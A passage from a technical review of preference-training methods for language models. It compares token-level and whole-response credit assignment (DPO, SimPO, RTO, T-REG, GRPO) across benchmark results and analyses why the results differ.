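| About 25 most frequent | 48.2 |
| About 50 most frequent | 53.1 |
| About 100 most frequent | 42.7 |
| 50 at random | 50.2 |

Masking the 25 most frequent tokens made the policy worse than DPO, and the paper does not explain why. If frequent tokens only added noise, masking them should have helped a little. The random mask is a weak control because most of the vocabulary is rare, so 50 random types cover very little text. A stronger control would mask random types that make up the same share of the text as the frequent tokens. Saini and colleagues did this when they analyzed their data, but not when they trained policies.

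Another simple rule compares the two responses and gives more weight to the words that differ. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to stop a therapy chatbot for autistic children from agreeing with wrong answers. A language model created response pairs with as few edits as possible between them. In the rejected response, edited tokens get a weight of 2 and shared tokens 0.5, while all tokens in the preferred response keep a weight of 1. The contributions of a shared opening such as "Water boils at" therefore no longer cancel, so training also makes the opening slightly more likely. Setting the weight of shared tokens close to zero worked less well.

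The table gives the percentage of 182 test cases in which the chatbot avoided this fault, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Training | Llama 3 8B (Chinese version) | Yi-1.5 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6 | 79.7 | 86.8 |
| ConfPO | 73.1 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| OTPO | 78.6 | 79.7 | 90.1 |
| TD-DPO | 88.5 | 89.0 | 92.3 |

Lai and colleagues attribute ConfPO's low scores partly to the policy being unsure about only about 60% of the faulty tokens. TD-DPO had an easier task because the training data had already isolated the decisive words, and the responses were only about 15 Chinese characters long. When the researchers created pairs without asking for minimal edits, TD-DPO lost its lead. Its score with Qwen fell to 87.9%, while OTPO's was 89.0%, a difference of only two test cases.

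## Token-level credit compared with sequence-level direct alignment

To be worth its extra cost, token-level credit has to beat methods that never assign it. One of these is DPO. Another is SimPO (simple preference optimization), a direct alignment method from 2024. SimPO also learns from whole-response comparisons, but it drops the reference model and scores a response by the average log probability of its tokens:

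$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{T_w} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. Dividing by length keeps a score from changing just because a response has more tokens.

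### Two studies with different winners

Zhong and colleagues compared RTO, which gives PPO token rewards from a DPO model, with several whole-response methods. Zhou and colleagues later reran RTO alongside T-REG on two other starting models. Each table cell gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Training | Llama 3 8B (RTO study) | Llama 3 8B Instruct (T-REG study) | Gemma 2 9B (T-REG study) |
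|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.2 / 8.9 | 26.0 / 22.3 | 51.1 / 40.8 |
| DPO | 17.4 / 13.8 | 47.0 / 35.9 | 68.9 / 58.6 |
| SimPO | 25.5 / 15.2 | 52.5 / 33.1 | 73.5 / 63.0 |
| PPO | 19.5 / 15.6 | not tested | not tested |
| RTO | 27.0 / 21.4 | 49.2 / 37.6 | 67.6 / 63.1 |
| DPO with T-REG | not tested | 50.8 / 40.3 | 70.3 / 60.2 |
| SimPO with T-REG | not tested | 53.8 / 34.4 | 74.5 / 64.2 |

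RTO won both tests in its own study. In the rerun, SimPO beat RTO on AlpacaEval with both models, by 3.3 and 5.9 points, and DPO also beat it with Gemma. RTO compared better on Arena-Hard, which has more coding and expert questions. It beat DPO with both models and SimPO with Llama, and practically tied with SimPO with Gemma.

T-REG improved both DPO and SimPO in every column, by between 1.0 and 4.4 points. On AlpacaEval, however, changing the whole-response loss from DPO to SimPO gained more (5.5 and 4.6 points) than adding token-level rewards to DPO (3.8 and 1.4).

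Other token-level methods rank differently from one paper to the next. TDPO beat DPO by 2.7 points on AlpacaEval in the RTO study, but both of its variants lost to DPO in the T-REG study. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, TDPO beat DPO with Llama but lost with Mistral. SePO, which trains on selected tokens, beat DPO by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval with Llama. With Gemma, it produced degenerate text even after Zhou and colleagues tuned it extensively.

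Uneven tuning may explain some of these reversals. Zhou and colleagues took their basic settings from the extensive search in the SimPO paper and tried three strengths for T-REG's extra term. For RTO, SePO and TDPO, they reasonably searched within the ranges recommended for each method, but those ranges came from experiments with other models and data.

### Fresh responses and stored responses

RTO and PPO learn from responses that the policy generates during training, while DPO and SimPO learn from stored preference pairs. If RTO outperforms DPO, the cause could therefore be fresher data rather than token-level credit.

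The two studies also used different stored pairs. Zhong and colleagues took theirs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many models. Zhou and colleagues had the starting model write five answers to each prompt, then used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 4 points in the first study and by 21 points with Llama in the second. RTO beat DPO by 9.6 points in the first study. In the second, it beat DPO by 2.2 points with Llama but trailed it by 1.3 with Gemma.

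Much of RTO's original lead over DPO probably came from training on the policy's own responses. The starting models and the source of the labels also changed, so the comparison can't show exactly how much.

A further experiment with Gemma shows how much data can matter. Zhou and colleagues added answers from GPT-4 Turbo to the pool and used WPO, a variant of DPO for responses that the policy didn't write. The model scored 76.7% on AlpacaEval without token rewards, 7.8 points above DPO. Adding T-REG raised the score by another 1.3 points.

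### Weak baselines and extra information

Comparing RTO with PPO removes the difference between fresh and stored responses but introduces others. In the RTO study, PPO's reward model and value function were eight times the size of RTO's, but RTO also used a DPO model and a lower learning rate for the policy. RTO's 7.5-point lead over PPO on AlpacaEval could reflect any of these differences.

In a second experiment, Zhong and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, and the PPO baseline was clearly weak. GPT-4 preferred the starting model's summaries to PPO's in 59 of 100 comparisons, so PPO seems to have made the model worse. RTO won 67% of comparisons against PPO, the same as against the starting model. Its 61% win rate against DPO is more informative, though with 100 comparisons the standard error is about 5 points.

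TLCR also uses extra information, which comes from GPT-4's revisions of the rejected responses. To check whether this information alone explains TLCR's results, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model to prefer each revision to the original, then used it in PPO. The table gives the MT-Bench scores.

| Training | Reward | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | none | 3.90 |
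| PPO with the GPT-4 revisions | one per response | 4.21 |
| DPO | one comparison per pair | 4.33 |
| PPO with the human preferences | one per response | 4.68 |
| ReMax | one per response | 4.76 |
| TLCR | one per token | 5.04 |

The revisions were clearly not enough by themselves. But the control isn't quite fair, because its reward model was trained only on pairs that differ by small edits, and during PPO it had to compare responses that differ in many ways. A better control would have trained the reward model on both the human preferences and the revisions.

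The gap is also narrower for ReMax, a simpler algorithm than PPO and the best of the whole-response methods. TLCR beat ReMax by 0.28 and PPO by 0.36. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred TLCR's answers to PPO's 77% of the time and to ReMax's 67% of the time. *TLCR* also reports a small human evaluation, in which five people each chose the best of four answers to 100 prompts. They chose TLCR's answer 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

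### Judges that favor long answers

AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, and the unit that receives the reward can change how long a policy's answers are. Yin and colleagues trained policies with PPO on the same preference data, using either one reward per response or one per token. They reported AlpacaEval win rates with and without a correction for length:

| Starting model | Reward per | Corrected | Uncorrected | Average characters |
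|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | response | 27.1 | 29.1 | 2,164 |
| Phi-3-mini | token | 27.8 | 26.5 | 1,940 |
| Phi-3.1-mini | response | 19.4 | 14.8 | 1,542 |
| Phi-3.1-mini | token | 22.5 | 19.3 | 1,687 |
| Llama 3 8B | response | 21.2 | 21.0 | 2,218 |
| Llama 3 8B | token | 23.8 | 20.9 | 1,744 |

With Phi-3-mini, the correction reverses the ranking. With Llama, it turns a tie into a 2.6-point lead for the model trained with token rewards, whose answers were about a fifth shorter. Only with Phi-3.1-mini is the result clear both with and without the correction.

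The correction also widens SimPO's lead over DPO, from 1.1 to 5.5 points in the T-REG study with Llama. With Gemma, T-REG raised DPO's corrected win rate by 1.4 points but lowered the uncorrected rate by 0.5 points.

Some gains from token-level credit can't be explained by longer answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested TBPO, which applies a preference model at each token position, on 200 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. Two AI judges gave TBPO the highest length-corrected win rates, and its answers were shorter than those of the competing methods.

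### Experiments that change only the granularity

The best-controlled experiments keep the reward fixed and change only where in the response it is applied. The table gives results for RTO's token rewards (Zhong and colleagues) and the segment reward model (Yin and colleagues).

| Reward held fixed | Where PPO receives it | AlpacaEval (corrected) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTO's rewards | End of the response | 21.1 | 12.1 |
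| RTO's rewards | End of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.7 |
| RTO's rewards | Each token | 27.0 | 21.4 |
| Segment model's scores | End of the response | 27.2 | 30.9 |
| Segment model's scores | Each segment | 31.1 | 34.0 |

These results are good evidence that earlier rewards help PPO, by about 4 to 6 points on AlpacaEval. When all its rewards came at the end, RTO did only slightly better than ordinary PPO on AlpacaEval and worse on Arena-Hard.

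But the size of the gain depends on how well PPO handles a reward at the end. Zhong and colleagues set λ, which controls PPO's reliance on its value function, to 0.95. A reward at the last token therefore has 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, of its full weight in the update for a token 100 positions earlier. That update depends almost entirely on the value function's estimates. Setting λ to 1, or using an algorithm such as RLOO, would apply the final reward to the earlier token directly. In the Q-RM experiments, using RLOO removed about half of the token-level method's lead, so part of the 6 points may come from a poor value function.

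In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen and colleagues compared whole-response, sentence and token credit using the same reward model and training budget. Their combined method reached the highest final reward, followed by token credit, sentence credit and whole-response credit. The methods with higher final rewards also moved the policy further from the reference model. Finer credit may therefore have acted partly like a higher learning rate, moving the policy further in the same number of steps. For part of training, sentence credit achieved higher rewards than token credit while keeping the policy closer to the reference model. This is better evidence of efficiency than the final reward.

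TBPO and BPO allow a similar comparison within direct alignment. TBPO takes its loss function from BPO, which applies the same family of losses to whole responses. Averaged over the six general tests used for TBPO, BPO scored 58.3 with Mistral 7B and 65.7 with Llama 3 8B, slightly below DPO and well below TBPO's best results of 61.0 and 70.5. Both methods used the same family of losses and learned from the same stored pairs, so neither the new loss function nor fresh responses explains the gain. However, TBPO also averages its loss over positions, which changes how response length affects training.

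Finer-grained credit does better more consistently in these controlled comparisons than in the benchmark tables. The comparisons don't show that the token is the best unit, since segment-level credit outperformed token-level credit in all of Yin and colleagues' experiments. All of the comparisons, including those in the 2026 papers, also used models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters.

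### Why one score per response works

Giving every word in a response the same credit looks crude, but on average it pushes the policy in the right direction. For responses sampled from the current policy, a standard result in reinforcement learning says that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t, y_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where *R* is the score of the whole response and *A* is the exact advantage of each token. Anything in the score that doesn't depend on a token averages out of that token's update.

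In the boiling-water example, the policy writes "100" with probability 0.6, and the average score is 0.5. With whole-response scores, the average push on the network's output for "100" is 0.6 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.9. Exact token credit also gives 0.9. Under both methods, words the policy always writes get no push on average.

Token-level credit can reduce noise in the training updates. Suppose a response contains 101 independent decisions, each of which raises or lowers the score by 1. The update for one decision then includes the effects of the other 100, which typically add up to about 10 in either direction. Averaging over about 100 rollouts reduces this noise to the size of the decision's own effect. Exact token credit would remove the noise, so the potential benefit grows with the number of decisions that affect the score. In practice, token credit is imperfect and replaces some of this noise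 with its own errors, which may not average out.

### Cancellation between good and bad rollouts

Comparing rollouts of the same prompt removes some of the noise. Suppose GRPO samples the two boiling-water answers and gives them advantages of +1 and −1. "Water boils at" follows the same text in both, so its two updates cancel. The policy assigns probability 1 to "degrees" and "Celsius", so their gradients are zero. Only the number contributes to the update, even though GRPO gave every word in each answer the same credit.

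Longer responses soon diverge, so most of their shared words follow different text. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, argue that much of the cancellation still happens. They approximate the change in a token's log probability after one update as

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle\Big)$$

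Here η is the step size, *N* is the number of tokens in the batch, $A_j$ is the advantage of the rollout that contains token *j*, and $g_j$ is the gradient of the token's log probability. The first term is the token's own contribution, and the second adds the effects of all the other tokens, which matter because all tokens share the same network.

To find out which tokens affect each other, Cheng and colleagues consider only the last layer of the network. For two occurrences of the same word, with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$, they get

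$$\langle g_j, g_k \rangle \approx \langle h_j, h_k \rangle\, (1 - p_j)(1 - p_k)$$

where *h* is the network's internal representation of the text before the word. (The formula leaves out a term for other words that the policy might have written, which is small if their probability is spread widely.) Different words usually affect each other much less. The interaction is therefore strongest between identical words that the policy was unsure about.

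Suppose "therefore" appears in one good and one bad solution, with a probability of 0.5 each time. Let the representations have length 1 and an inner product of 0.8. In the good solution, the word's own occurrence contributes 0.25 and the occurrence in the bad solution contributes −0.2, for a total of 0.05. If a second bad solution also contains "therefore" and contributes another −0.2, the total becomes −0.15, and the word becomes less likely even in the good solution.

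Such reversals are common. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on math problems with GRPO, the probabilities of nearly half of all tokens moved in the opposite direction from their rollout's advantage. A similar proportion of tokens became more likely in good and bad rollouts. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers trained only on good rollouts.

They also tested the predicted interactions directly by leaving selected tokens out of an update. Leaving out identical, low-confidence tokens made the token under study less likely in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% when randomly selected tokens were left out.

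### Does cancellation find the right tokens?

To test whether cancellation directs updates toward useful tokens or only makes the updates smaller, Cheng and colleagues sampled continuations with and without particular tokens. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely were more valuable on average than those it had made less likely, in both good and bad rollouts. Training only on good rollouts mostly reinforced formatting and stock phrases, while GRPO shifted the emphasis toward words that matter to the reasoning.

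The differences in value are small, measured in thousandths of the probability of solving the problem. They grew with larger batches or more rollouts per prompt, as the hypothesis predicts.

Within a batch, cancellation isolates words that correlate with good scores, whether or not they caused those scores. If both answers with "100" happen to begin with "Normally" and neither answer with "90" does, training will reinforce "Normally" too. More rollouts make such coincidences rarer, which is another reason larger batches help.

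The hypothesis also suggests a way to improve whole-response training. GRPO software often divides rollouts at random among several updates, which separates rollouts for the same prompt. Cheng and colleagues tested keeping those rollouts together, balancing the number of good and bad rollouts in each update, and doing both. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Same prompt together | Balanced | Both |
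|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain is partly due to ordinary GRPO collapsing during training with the 7-billion-parameter model. Balancing also discards some rollouts, so each update needs more of them. Even so, changing the batching improved results by 1.7 to 7.2 points without token rewards, so a token-level method that beats a poorly batched baseline by a few points may not beat a well-batched one.

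These experiments use right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, but the algebra also applies to preference scores, as long as the algorithm compares rollouts of the same prompt. DPO benefits in a similar way, because its gradient subtracts the rejected response's term from the preferred response's term. However, DPO compares only two responses per prompt, and they may share fewer words if different models wrote them. This could be another reason DPO did so much better in the T-REG study, where one model wrote both responses.

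*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) offers another explanation. During training, the gradient for a late token passes back through the attention layers to the representations of earlier tokens. The paper argues that this gradient carries information about how earlier computation affected later rewards, much as a value function would. It predicts the largest gains for models in which this signal is strong and which still have room to improve. This explanation is compatible with the previous one, which concerns interactions between tokens in a batch rather than computation within a response.

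### What developers use

Whole-response credit is still the common choice, and Lambert reports that this is true in preference training too. Cheng and colleagues describe GRPO and its variants as widely adopted for tasks with checkable answers, and cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example of these methods' strong results. According to *PS-PPO* (2026), the practical reasons for dropping PPO's value function are that it takes a lot of memory and computation and that errors in its estimates can make training unstable.

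Direct alignment is popular because it is simple, but in 2025 Zhong and colleagues saw little evidence that it could produce leading models without PPO. The largest laboratories rarely publish enough detail to determine which methods their current models use.

The move away from value functions may not be permanent. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) argues that their instability in long reasoning tasks comes mostly from how developers run the optimization, and that small, low-variance policy updates restore stable training. Its method trains a value function on final outcomes and then freezes it. The frozen model estimates the chance of success at every point in a response, and PPO uses these estimates to compute token-level advantages. The model can also score a rollout before the policy finishes generating it. For long responses, where generation takes most of the compute, token-level estimates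 could therefore use less compute than waiting for a single score at the end.
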